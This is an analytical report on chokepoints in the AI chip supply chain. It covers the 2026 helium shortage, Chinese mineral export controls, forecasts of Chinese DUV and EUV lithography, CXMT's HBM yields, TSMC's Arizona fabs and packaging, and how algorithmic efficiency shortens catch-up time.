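*Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reports that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption by the end of July. In November Sophia Hayes, a chemist who follows the helium market, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. Polar kept running even though one of its three suppliers was rationing helium.

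Company profits are weak evidence of chip output in a year when memory prices multiplied. Samsung's average memory price in the first nine months was about 3.7 times the 2025 average, so it could have reported record results while making fewer chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits* gives more direct evidence, reporting that both companies' production lines were running without a break. Shipments of NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and servers, also grew 6 percent in the third quarter, measured by capacity, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026*.

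Small losses are still possible. Denser chips can raise the total memory capacity shipped even if a fab processes slightly fewer wafers, and the Reuters report in The Straits Times mentions disruption to companies in China and elsewhere without naming a fab. But customers were competing for every available memory chip, so they would probably have noticed if a leading fab had stopped for weeks.

The shortage continues. Qatar shipped about 1.4 LNG cargoes a day in November, the most since the war began but about half the pre-war volume, according to Soha's *Qatar báo tin vui lớn đến cả thế giới*. Satellites detected heat from nine of Ras Laffan's 14 LNG production lines. *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the damaged lines should restart by mid-2029.

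Helium output should recover at roughly the same pace as LNG output, although the condition of the helium equipment is unclear. Kornbluth, a consultant, said in October that the shortage would likely end "tomorrow" if the strait reopened, according to Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026). That seems optimistic, because he had earlier told Physics Today that production would need months to recover after a reopening.

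### A new dependence on American helium

Wang warns that the move to American helium creates a new concentration risk. The customs figures support this for Japan, but less clearly for Taiwan and South Korea. The table uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how concentrated each importer's supply is by country. The starting year is 2022 for Japan and 2025 for the other two. The values are approximate because the figures do not cover every supplier.

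| Importer of inert gases | US share before | US share in 2026 | Index before | Index in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | under 4% | nearly 60% | about 7,700 | about 4,500 |
| South Korea | about 28% | nearly 56% | 3,800–4,100 | about 4,300 |
| Japan | about 28% | over 83% | at most 3,500 | at least 6,900 |

Taiwan's helium imports were less concentrated in early 2026 than in 2025, because it had depended so heavily on Qatar. The larger problem is that all three countries now buy mainly from the United States. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* notes that most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming. An accident there would disrupt both Taiwan's logic fabs and South Korea's memory fabs at the same time.

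If Qatar and Exxon were the only two approved sources, they formed a minimal cut set of order two. Losing either one leaves the other as a single point of failure until somebody adds a third. The Chinese company Guangdong Huate Gas is becoming a third source. It now mass-produces ultra-pure helium with ASML's certification, although China's whole annual capacity for this grade is only about 1.2 million cubic metres.

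In October the US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal finance available to producers. Audrey Robertson, an assistant secretary at the department, called helium a potential "single point of failure". That description fits the gas itself, since Polar would have to shut down without it, but it did not fit Qatar, the supplier that had failed.

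### Rare earths in 2010 and neon in 2022

The outcome in 2026 resembled two earlier episodes. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler near islands that both countries claim, and shipments of Chinese rare earths to Japan reportedly stopped for about two months. China mined about 97 percent of the world's supply at the time and had cut its export quotas that summer. Prices of some rare earths rose tenfold or more before falling back.

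*Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* (Gholz and Hughes, 2021) argues that market adjustment reduced the effect of the cutoff. Manufacturers drew on stocks and used less, some exporters evaded the quotas, and mines in Australia and California began or resumed production. But China still controls 91 percent of rare earth processing, according to *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies* (S&P Global, 2026).

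After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, two Ukrainian companies that purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon stopped work. Fabs use neon in the lasers of DUV lithography machines. Prices rose several-fold, but no leading chipmaker announced a shutdown. South Korea responded by looking for other suppliers and starting domestic production. It was less well protected against a shortage of helium, which the invasion had also made scarce.

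### China's controls on gallium, germanium and rare earths

China's recent mineral controls are a harder test because one government controls nearly all the supply and can choose its targets. In July 2023 Beijing announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August 1. American buying almost stopped on the first full trading day afterwards, according to Fastmarkets. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States.

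The ban may have changed little, because licensing had already stopped the direct trade in gallium and germanium. China had sent neither metal directly to the United States since the licensing rules began, according to Fastmarkets' *China suspends export prohibition on gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials to US*. Any Chinese metal that American companies were still using must have come from stocks or through other countries.

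Despite high prices and political alarm, no large new producer had appeared two years later. China made 99 percent of the world's primary gallium in 2025, according to US Geological Survey estimates quoted in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Anyone who builds a rival recovery plant has to believe that Beijing will not flood the market once the plant opens.

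China suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce and has extended the suspension until January 27, 2027. Exports still require a license, and a separate ban on sales to American military users remains in place, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

The rare-earth controls followed a similar course. China required licences for seven of the elements in April 2025 and widened the controls in October. It suspended the October measures under the truce and has extended that suspension to January 10, 2027. The suspension does not cover the April licences. China later targeted individual companies, denying export permits for rare earths and other dual-use goods to 10 American companies in June 2026 (Sadden, 2026) and to 14 European ones in July.

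Unlike the helium shock, these controls stopped some factories. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for about a week in May 2025 because it lacked rare-earth magnets. The danger varies among the rare earths. Henry Sanderson, a minerals researcher quoted by S&P Global (2026), thinks yttrium is the main American exposure and does not believe neodymium is in short supply outside China.

### Comparing the shortages

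The figures below are approximate, particularly for the two older cases, and several of the stocks were never public.

| Case | Supply affected | Stocks | Time to a new source | Price | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths, 2010 | 97% of mining | Some, size unclear | About two years for new mines | Tenfold or more for some elements | No large stoppage known |
| Neon, 2022 | About half of chip-grade supply | Weeks to months | Months | Several-fold | No leading fab known to have stopped |
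| Gallium, from 2023 | 99% of production | Unclear | No large source by 2025 | Sharp rise outside China | No large stoppage known |
| Rare earths, from 2025 | 91% of processing | Too small for some carmakers | No source of similar size | Varied by element | Short closures at some car plants |
| Helium, 2026 | About 30% of world supply | Six weeks to several months | About three months | Spot price tripled | No fab known to have stopped |

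To prevent a shortage, a stock has to last until new suppliers can deliver. If a stock covers s months of normal use and a fraction g of the usual supply is missing, it lasts s/g months. A three-month stock of helium would last ten months with a shortfall of 30 percent, but only about three and a half months if a fab in Taiwan lost the 88 percent that had come from Qatar. That was probably long enough for American helium to arrive. If a new gallium plant took three years to build, a country that lost 99 percent of its supply would need a stock of almost three years' use.

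Gallium and germanium, whose suppliers are the hardest to replace, are also the most practical to stockpile, because solid metal keeps for years and chipmakers need only small quantities. Helium is harder to store because it boils away, but several countries sell it. Taiwan's chip industry has still asked its government for a strategic helium reserve, which would require caverns or constant replenishment.

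### Why survival may not prove resilience

Governments ended several of these shortages before buyers had run out of options. The reported embargo on Japan lasted about two months in 2010, and the truce of 2025 came seven months after China's first rare-earth licences. According to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times, those controls helped make Washington back down. If so, American manufacturers avoided greater losses partly because their government gave in to the pressure. The small number of factory closures is then poor evidence that the United States could have held out for two years.

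Helium also had advantages that many AI inputs lack. The attackers were not trying to cut off chipmakers' helium, and the main alternative supplier was friendly to the countries that needed it. Exxon's plant already existed, so new customers needed contracts and containers rather than a new technology. Chipmakers used only a fifth of the world's supply and could get more by outbidding other buyers.

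A 30 percent loss of HBM would be much harder to absorb, because there are few buyers with less urgent needs whom AI chip designers could outbid. If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines, another company would have to learn how to build them.

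## New toolmakers and new fabs

Replacing ASML or the three established HBM makers takes much longer than finding another helium supplier, because a newcomer has to learn to make the product and then produce it in volume.

### From prototype to volume

A new lithography machine begins as a prototype that shows the principle works, perhaps by producing light of the right wavelength. Engineers then develop it into a working tool that exposes wafers quickly and aligns each layer accurately with the ones beneath it (overlay). A chipmaker has to qualify a manufacturing process around the tool, adjusting the other steps until the chips meet specifications. It then has to raise the yield, the share of chips that are usable. Meanwhile, the toolmaker has to build and service enough machines for whole fabs.

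ASML took about 14 years to get from its first EUV demonstration tools to five-nanometre production. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written with the publication The Substrate, ASML shipped the demonstration tools from 2006 to 2008, a full prototype in 2010 and its first high-volume model in 2017. Samsung and TSMC began commercial production with EUV in 2019, and TSMC used it for five-nanometre chips in 2020. ASML could truthfully have announced a working EUV machine in 2006, 13 years before fabs used EUV in commercial production.

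A prototype restores no lost output, so it cannot soften a cut. What counts is the number of usable chips:

usable chips = machines × wafers per machine × chips per wafer × yield

These factors multiply, so moderate weaknesses combine into a large one. If a new machine runs at half the speed of ASML's and the fab gets half the usual yield, ten of the new machines produce as many working chips as two and a half ASML machines would at the usual yield.

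Volume also helps toolmakers improve their machines, because they find faults by studying thousands of real wafers. TrendForce (2025) considers the data ASML has gathered this way over three decades a greater barrier than the machine's design. Fabs avoid newcomers' tools because they are inferior, but the tools stay inferior until fabs use them. Speaking about domestic lithography tools in 2023, a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine" in its fabs.

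### Why EUV is hard to copy

An EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers. In a dependency graph, the machine is an AND node, and many of its inputs have a single source. A laser hits droplets of tin and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Trumpf makes the lasers, and ASML bought Cymer, its supplier of light sources, in 2013. The optics come from a Carl Zeiss subsidiary that works exclusively with ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it. ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else, so a rival cannot order the same parts from them.

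A fab also needs masks, protective films for the masks and light-sensitive coatings made for EUV light. Chinese companies have barely begun work on EUV coatings, and they supply less than 1 percent of the coatings for older DUV machines. A fab that used a Chinese EUV machine with Japanese coatings would still be vulnerable to an embargo.

Nikon and Canon once dominated lithography, but neither produced a commercial EUV machine. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald in April 2026 that a country could not "brute-force" its way into the technology. TSMC, Intel and Samsung all invested in ASML to sustain it through the years before EUV sales, and its rivals had no such help.

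### A forecast based on ASML's history

In June 2026, AI Futures Project and The Substrate used ASML's history to estimate when China might reach two milestones. One is large-scale commercial use of domestic immersion DUV machines that can make seven-nanometre chips. The other is large-scale commercial use of domestic EUV machines for chips of five nanometres or finer. The arithmetic is the same for both:

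forecast year = starting year in China + years the same progress took elsewhere

The starting year depends on the method. The industry-level method starts when China began working on the technology and adds the time the world industry needed. The product-level method matches China's best current machine to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML needed from there.

| Milestone and method | Starting point in China | Years added | Forecast |
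|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry, early | 2002, founding of the toolmaker SMEE | 30 (1988–2018) | 2032 |
| DUV, industry, late | 2011, SMEE's first tool with an older DUV light source | 27 (1991–2018) | 2038 |
| DUV, product, early | 2025, a 28-nanometre prototype | 8 (2007–2015) | 2033 |
| DUV, product, late | 2025, the same prototype | 11 (2007–2018) | 2036 |
| EUV, industry, early | 2015, the "Made in China 2025" plan | 23 (1997–2020) | 2038 |
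| EUV, industry, late | 2021, the start of a serious effort | 23 (1997–2020) | 2044 |
| EUV, product, early | 2025, an EUV prototype | 12 (2008–2020) | 2037 |
| EUV, product, late | 2025, the same prototype | 14 (2006–2020) | 2039 |

The two methods give midpoints of 2035 and about 2034 for DUV, and 2041 and 2038 for EUV. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on one company's history and share most of the same finishing dates. The ranges reflect different choices of date, and they would be wider if several companies had succeeded and taken different lengths of time.

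The results also depend on which old machine the prototype resembles. AI Futures Project equates the Chinese DUV prototype with ASML's 2007 systems. The Financial Times compared it with ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out a year or two later. Using that comparison would move the product-level range for DUV one or two years earlier.

ASML's pace may also be a poor guide to DUV because demand was different. In 2007 nobody was pressing ASML for a machine that could make seven-nanometre chips, which TSMC began making in 2018, when its customers were ready for them. Chinese fabs want such a machine now. The industry-level method also has a further weakness, because it counts from 2002 for a company whose early DUV programme failed. The product-level dates are probably the better guide, though they may be somewhat late for DUV.

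A forecast based on ASML's EUV timetable is biased the other way, because ASML is the only company that succeeded. The forecast leaves out Nikon and Canon, which might have needed much longer or never managed it.

### Reasons to expect faster or slower progress

Chinese engineers know which approach works. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin, and a follower can start with tin. China has also hacked ASML several times, hired its former employees and bought second-hand parts through intermediaries. People in the Chinese EUV project told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without the former employees. The third phase of China's national chip fund has about $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its explicit targets, while ASML's suppliers had to justify their spending commercially.

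AI could speed up the work by writing control software, improving simulations and getting more information from each experiment. AI Futures Project does not quantify this effect and treats it as a large source of uncertainty. Experiments on optics and materials still take time, so writing software faster would shorten only part of the schedule.

However, ASML developed EUV with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, the world's best chipmakers. SMIC and China's memory makers are younger and have mostly been catching up. If their yields are already low, engineers may struggle to tell whether the scanner or another step caused a fault. Export controls on other advanced tools could also leave China without a suitable production line to test an EUV machine on. Many of China's component suppliers grew out of university research and have little experience of commercial production.

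These considerations suggest somewhat faster progress on DUV, where China has thousands of hours of experience with imported machines and can take them apart. They are more evenly balanced for EUV, because money and stolen designs do not quickly replace a missing supplier base.

### UBS and the official target

The bank UBS is more optimistic about Chinese DUV. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that UBS analysts expect high-volume manufacturing of immersion DUV machines within two to five years, or roughly 2028 to 2031. They do not expect a viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) adds that UBS considers a surge in Chinese patents encouraging.

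Much of the disagreement over DUV may arise because the forecasts use different milestones. A factory that made many reliable 28-nanometre machines could satisfy UBS's forecast, but AI Futures Project's also requires fabs to use the machines to make seven-nanometre chips at scale. Patents are a weak indicator of either milestone because they describe ideas and give little evidence of reliability. Chinese fabs could plausibly have domestic immersion machines for ordinary chips around 2030 but need several more years to make advanced chips with them in quantity.

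The two forecasts nearly agree on EUV. UBS judged China's light-source and laser technology to be where ASML's was 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines. Adding 15 years to 2026 gives 2041, the midpoint of the industry-level forecast.

The Chinese government wants its EUV prototype to produce chips by 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. The longer forecasts could still be right if the prototype met the government's 2028 target, since a laboratory could make a few working chips many years before a fab could make millions. The Korea Herald describes the 2028 goal as mass production, which would contradict those forecasts if achieved. Ahn thinks mass production is unlikely even within a decade.

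### The machines China has now

In July 2026, soon after the June forecast, the Chinese state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology began producing immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that the company has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, the start-up behind the 28-nanometre prototype. SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were due to receive the first machines in 2026.

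ASML supplies about 130 immersion systems in a typical year and has 98.7 percent of the market. China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, or 45 a year, so even 20 domestic machines would replace less than half of a year's imports. Each domestic machine would probably also do less work than an imported one. The source who described the programme to Reuters said the machines were far from matching ASML's and needed more testing. Analysts at JP Morgan cautioned that investors can learn little from a handful of tools about yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers.

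The Chinese machines also contain many critical components from Japan, according to Tom's Hardware, and late deliveries of these parts have limited 2026 output to about five machines. Aishengna gives Chinese fabs a second toolmaker, but they remain exposed to a Japanese embargo until Chinese suppliers can make the parts.

China has done much better with other equipment. Domestic suppliers won 35 percent of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, and more than 40 percent in etching and deposition. In lithography they had 18 percent, mostly in tools for older chips and packaging.

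China is closer to independence in older lithography. In November 2026 SMEE displayed a platform for the simpler dry lithography machines. The company says its machines have supported the production of more than 10 million wafers, according to Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*. This is a company's claim in a state newspaper, and it is somewhat at odds with AI Futures Project's finding that SMEE's more advanced dry tools hardly sold. If it is accurate, China has enough volume to remove the chokepoint, but only for less demanding layers and chips.

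Chinese EUV remains at the prototype stage. Engineers completed a machine in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025, partly from components of older ASML machines. It generated EUV light but had not exposed a wafer by August 2026. One Chinese team has built a light source that converts 3.42 percent of its laser energy into EUV light, while a commercial source needs about 5.5 percent. Another team has reached about 100 watts, compared with 600 watts in ASML's production machines. With a sixth of the light, a scanner would take much longer to expose each wafer.

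In October the start-up Langdao Silex showed another EUV light source, which it says uses 90 percent Chinese components and could reach the market in three to five years. A light source is only one part of a scanner, and Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that this one performs far below commercial requirements. Korean experts quoted in the article suspect that such announcements are meant to attract funding and persuade Washington that export controls are pointless.

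More informative news would be a Chinese fab publishing yields from Aishengna's machines, or Aishengna delivering close to 20 of them in 2027.

### Making fine patterns without EUV

Chinese fabs already use multiple patterning as a partial substitute for EUV. If the lines in a chip layer are too close together for a DUV machine to print at once, the fab divides them among several masks and exposes the layer several times. SMIC used this technique for its seven-nanometre phone chips, and its newer N+3 process packs transistors more densely.

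Each exposure adds to the cost. Chris Mack, a lithography expert interviewed in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, recalls an industry rule that three immersion exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and four cost more. Each additional pattern must also line up with everything beneath it, so small errors accumulate. Designers can leave more space between features to tolerate these errors, but this makes the chip larger, so fewer fit on a wafer.

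Larger chips also fail more often. If defects fall at random with an average density D, a chip of area A has none with probability:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator used two logic chips of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400. At an illustrative defect density of 0.2 per square centimetre, the yield would be 26 percent for the larger chip and 45 percent for the smaller one. If extra exposures raised the defect density to 0.3, the smaller chip's yield would fall to 30 percent. TSMC had made many of the earlier chips, so Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller ones to improve the yield at SMIC.

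SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI classes N+3 as a seven-nanometre process, but other analysts describe it as approaching five nanometres. Density is a safer comparison than the names of chip generations, which Mack considers almost meaningless.

Memory chips suit multiple patterning better than logic chips because their structures repeat. Micron made competitive memory without EUV for several generations by designing its products around the older machines. It eventually adopted EUV, and gets over 30 percent more memory from each wafer in the first generation that uses it. Mack doubts that anyone could ever make three-nanometre or two-nanometre logic chips economically without EUV.

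A fab without EUV machines can make fine patterns by multiple patterning on immersion machines, but nearly all of those come from ASML too. The fab also needs more of them, because a layer that needs four exposures takes four times as much scanner time as a layer that needs one. In the dependency graph, fine patterns can come from ASML's EUV machines OR ASML's immersion machines. Losing the EUV machines no longer stops production, but losing ASML's support for both would eventually stop it. Chinese fabs are therefore worried about a bill before the US Congress that would restrict the servicing of immersion machines.

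### Chinese high-bandwidth memory

CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, shows how long a new supplier can take to catch up even when the technology is well known. The city of Hefei helped found it in 2016, and it built its first products on designs from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory company. It also bought foreign tools and recruited experienced engineers abroad. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025, by which time it had an accumulated deficit of more than $5 billion. In 2026 it had about a tenth of the world's DRAM revenue.

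That decade of work produced ordinary memory. HBM requires larger memory chips that are harder to make, and the maker must then stack them without cracking, warping or overheating them. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that about 35 percent of CXMT's chips for eight-layer HBM3 passed the first tests and about 70 percent of the stacks survived assembly. Together these rates give an overall yield of about 25 percent.

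CXMT has since moved on to HBM3E, the next generation. It sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned to begin limited production by the end of 2026, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Its yield was 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. Samsung was already selling HBM4 by July, so CXMT is at least one generation behind in commercial production.

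No Chinese company could make HBM in volume as of November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT was building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai with a capacity of about 30,000 units a month, due by the end of the year. A smaller company, XMC, has been working since early 2024 on a line for 3,000 wafers a month, but nobody has confirmed that it produces anything. Huawei will present its own HBM design at a conference in February 2027, with twice as many data connections as the HBM4 standard. The conference programme gives no speed, capacity or yield for the design, as Barrientos notes in *Huawei Says It Can Beat Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron*.

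CXMT also has a commercial reason to move slowly. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as much memory as a wafer of its HBM, and the profit margin is higher. Its prospectus mentions no HBM project. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect government pressure to push more capacity into HBM:

| End of year | CXMT wafers for HBM, per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
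| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |

This would raise CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers from 1 percent in 2025 to 12 percent in 2028. But if its yield stayed at 25 percent and its competitors' at 70 percent, those wafers would provide only about 5 percent of the usable memory. CXMT would be politically independent of Washington, but for a buyer as large as China, it could replace only a small part of the three leading makers' supply.

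CXMT's expansion relies on imported equipment too. SMIC and CXMT have both bought tens of billions of dollars' worth of tools, and in 2025 SemiAnalysis found that they were still receiving large quantities of chemicals and materials that only foreign companies make. China can therefore replace SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron with its own memory makers and still depend on foreign suppliers.

### Does memory or logic limit Chinese accelerators?

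In 2025, HBM limited China's AI chip production more than logic chips did. Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend logic chips made by TSMC, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate reported by The Decoder. SMIC was also expanding its own advanced production. China had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the embargo, but Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026.

Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production in 2026 shows how the company has worked around the shortage.

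| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably a slower kind of memory from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16 percent of the 1.5 million accelerators use Chinese HBM. Huawei describes the memory in the 950PR as HBM of its own design, but Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph that the memory is too far from the logic chips to be HBM. The 950PR moves data half as fast as the 910C, which matters less for processing a prompt than for generating an answer. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for processing prompts and saves its HBM for chips that generate answers.

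AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates that Chinese HBM production in 2026 could supply about 600,000 accelerators, assuming a yield of 70 percent. At 25 percent, the same calculation gives about 215,000, close to Epoch AI's 240,000, although the two estimates assume different accelerators. The recent reports on CXMT's yield support the lower yield assumption.

To see how the limit may change, Epoch AI compares Nvidia's total computing power with what Huawei could produce using only Chinese HBM. The gap is the product of two ratios:

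gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which gives it nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much HBM and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total of about 100 times as much. Memory therefore limits how many accelerators Huawei can make now, while weaker logic and packaging will increasingly limit what each one can do. Much of that weakness comes from lithography, since SMIC cannot match TSMC's density without EUV.

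These estimates use SemiAnalysis's forecasts of wafer capacity, so they do not independently confirm those forecasts. Epoch AI also tried a much more optimistic case for 2030, with 18 times as many Chinese wafers going to HBM as at the end of 2026. In that case, Huawei's output would reach only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

Morgan Stanley expects China's self-sufficiency in AI chips to rise from 42 percent in 2025 to 70 percent in 2030. This need not conflict with Epoch AI's forecast, because a country can meet most of its own demand and still have far less computing power than its rival. The HBM cut may become soft if China's goal is a steady domestic supply of modest accelerators, but remain hard if its goal is to match Nvidia's output.

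### New fabs in Arizona

A company can reproduce its own process much more quickly. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, and the plant entered volume production in late 2024. It makes four-nanometre chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators.

TSMC was installing equipment in its second Arizona fab in December 2026 and plans to start volume production there in the second half of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment should begin arriving at the third fab in September 2027. If the third fab takes as long as the second to go from installation to production, it will start production in 2028. TSMC was preparing the site for a fourth fab in July, and it broke ground on the campus's fifth phase on December 4. The full plan is for ten fabs, two packaging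 plants and a research centre, at a cost of $265 billion.

The Blackwell chips have had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York* reports that Amkor, an American company, is expected to start packaging in 2028 and that TSMC's own Arizona packaging plant is expected to open in 2029. In June 2026, TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement that lets TSMC buy packaging and testing from Amkor, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026).

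Amkor will also enlarge its Arizona site by about 60,000 square metres. KJZZ's *Semiconductor growth like Amkor expansion is 'transformative' for Phoenix, expert says* (2026) reports that construction should begin in 2027 and finish by the end of 2029, and that Nvidia has placed a very large order with the company. The number of accelerators Amkor will be able to package can't be inferred from floor space, so it is hard to say how much of TSMC's Taiwanese capacity the site could replace.

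From the first half of 2028, GlobalFoundries will make silicon interposers, the bases that connect logic to HBM, in New York for TSMC's CoWoS packaging process. The $2 billion agreement does not cover the equipment that attaches the chips to the interposer, or the later assembly and testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*. Unless those steps are done in the United States, American interposers would have to go to Taiwan as well.

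Intel already offers advanced packaging in the United States. But designers tailor an interposer to the size, position and power needs of the chips on it, so a company with a CoWoS design would probably have to rework the package before Intel could make it. Intel is therefore a better alternative for a future accelerator than for one already in production.

### One cut removed, another left

A dependency graph that separates plants by location shows what these projects change. Let W stand for TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, Z for its fabs in Arizona, Q for packaging plants in Taiwan, R for packaging plants in the United States, A for ASML and H for the supply of HBM. For an accelerator that can use any of these plants, the structure function is:

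φ = A · H · (W + Z) · (Q + R)

Until an American plant can package the accelerator, R equals 0 and the last bracket reduces to Q. A blockade of Taiwan would remove both W and Q. The Arizona fab could keep making logic, but nobody could finish the accelerators. More logic from the second, third and fourth Arizona fabs would not change this result.

Once an American packager is ready, the cut {Q} becomes {Q, R}, and Taiwan is no longer a single point of failure in this graph. Output after a blockade still could not exceed the smaller of Arizona's logic capacity and America's packaging capacity. The order in which the plants open therefore matters, and the packaging plants are several years behind the logic plants.

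TSMC still owns both W and Z, so sanctions against the company, or a failure in a process that all its fabs share, could stop the logic supply even if Amkor's plant were running. A second foundry would remove that cut, but designers would have to adapt their accelerators to its process.

ASML remains a single point of failure. It builds only about 70 EUV machines a year, and Samsung recently ordered about 20, more than a quarter of a year's production, for one site in South Korea. TSMC's Arizona fabs will draw on the same supply.

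## Algorithmic efficiency: needing less of a controlled input

A country that can neither buy advanced chips nor make its own can still try to get more out of the chips it has. Developers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less computing. These methods need no clean rooms or imported lenses, and they reduce the need for logic, memory and packaging at the same time. They could therefore lessen the effect of cuts that would take a decade or more to remove by building factories.

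### The catch-up formula

The simplest model multiplies physical computing, T, by algorithmic efficiency, A:

C = A × T

Here C is an index of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this the conventional model. Researchers can measure C and T, so they infer A from the ratio C/T, much as economists attribute to technology any growth that labour and capital do not explain.

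Suppose a leading company trains a model today and a rival has R times less computing. The rival can match that model once efficiency has risen R-fold. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the wait t satisfies gᵗ = R, so:

t = ln R / ln g

With a tenfold disadvantage, the wait is about 2.1 years (2.303/1.099) at g = 3 and about 0.9 years (2.303/2.565) at g = 13. The table gives the wait in years for other cases.

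| Computing disadvantage (R) | g = 1.5 | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 11.4 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

Catch-up time grows with the logarithm of the disadvantage, so a hundredfold disadvantage takes only twice as long to overcome as a tenfold one. At g = 3, an embargo that leaves its target with a hundredth of the leader's computing, instead of a tenth, delays the target by 2.1 more years.

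The formula assumes that the rival learns every new method immediately and that its computing power stays the same. If its computing power grows by a factor h each year, the denominator becomes ln g + ln h. At g = 3, a rival that also doubled its computing power every year would overcome a tenfold disadvantage in about 1.3 years.

### How fast efficiency grows

The answer depends heavily on g, and estimates differ according to whether they concern training a model or running one.

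The oldest estimates for training come from image recognition. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a study which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an early model, fell 97.7 percent between 2012 and 2019 (g of about 1.7). Another study extended the data to 2022 and found that the requirement halved every nine months (g of about 2.5).

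*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5 times a year. A later critique suggested that the true gain might be ten times smaller, because developers tended to adopt better methods and larger budgets together. That would still leave g at about 2. Both figures cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Recent progress in capability may have been faster because of later stages, such as training a model to reason. A g of 3 is somewhat optimistic as a long-run average for training, but not extreme.

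Prices for running models have fallen much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games with the cheapest model able to do so. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

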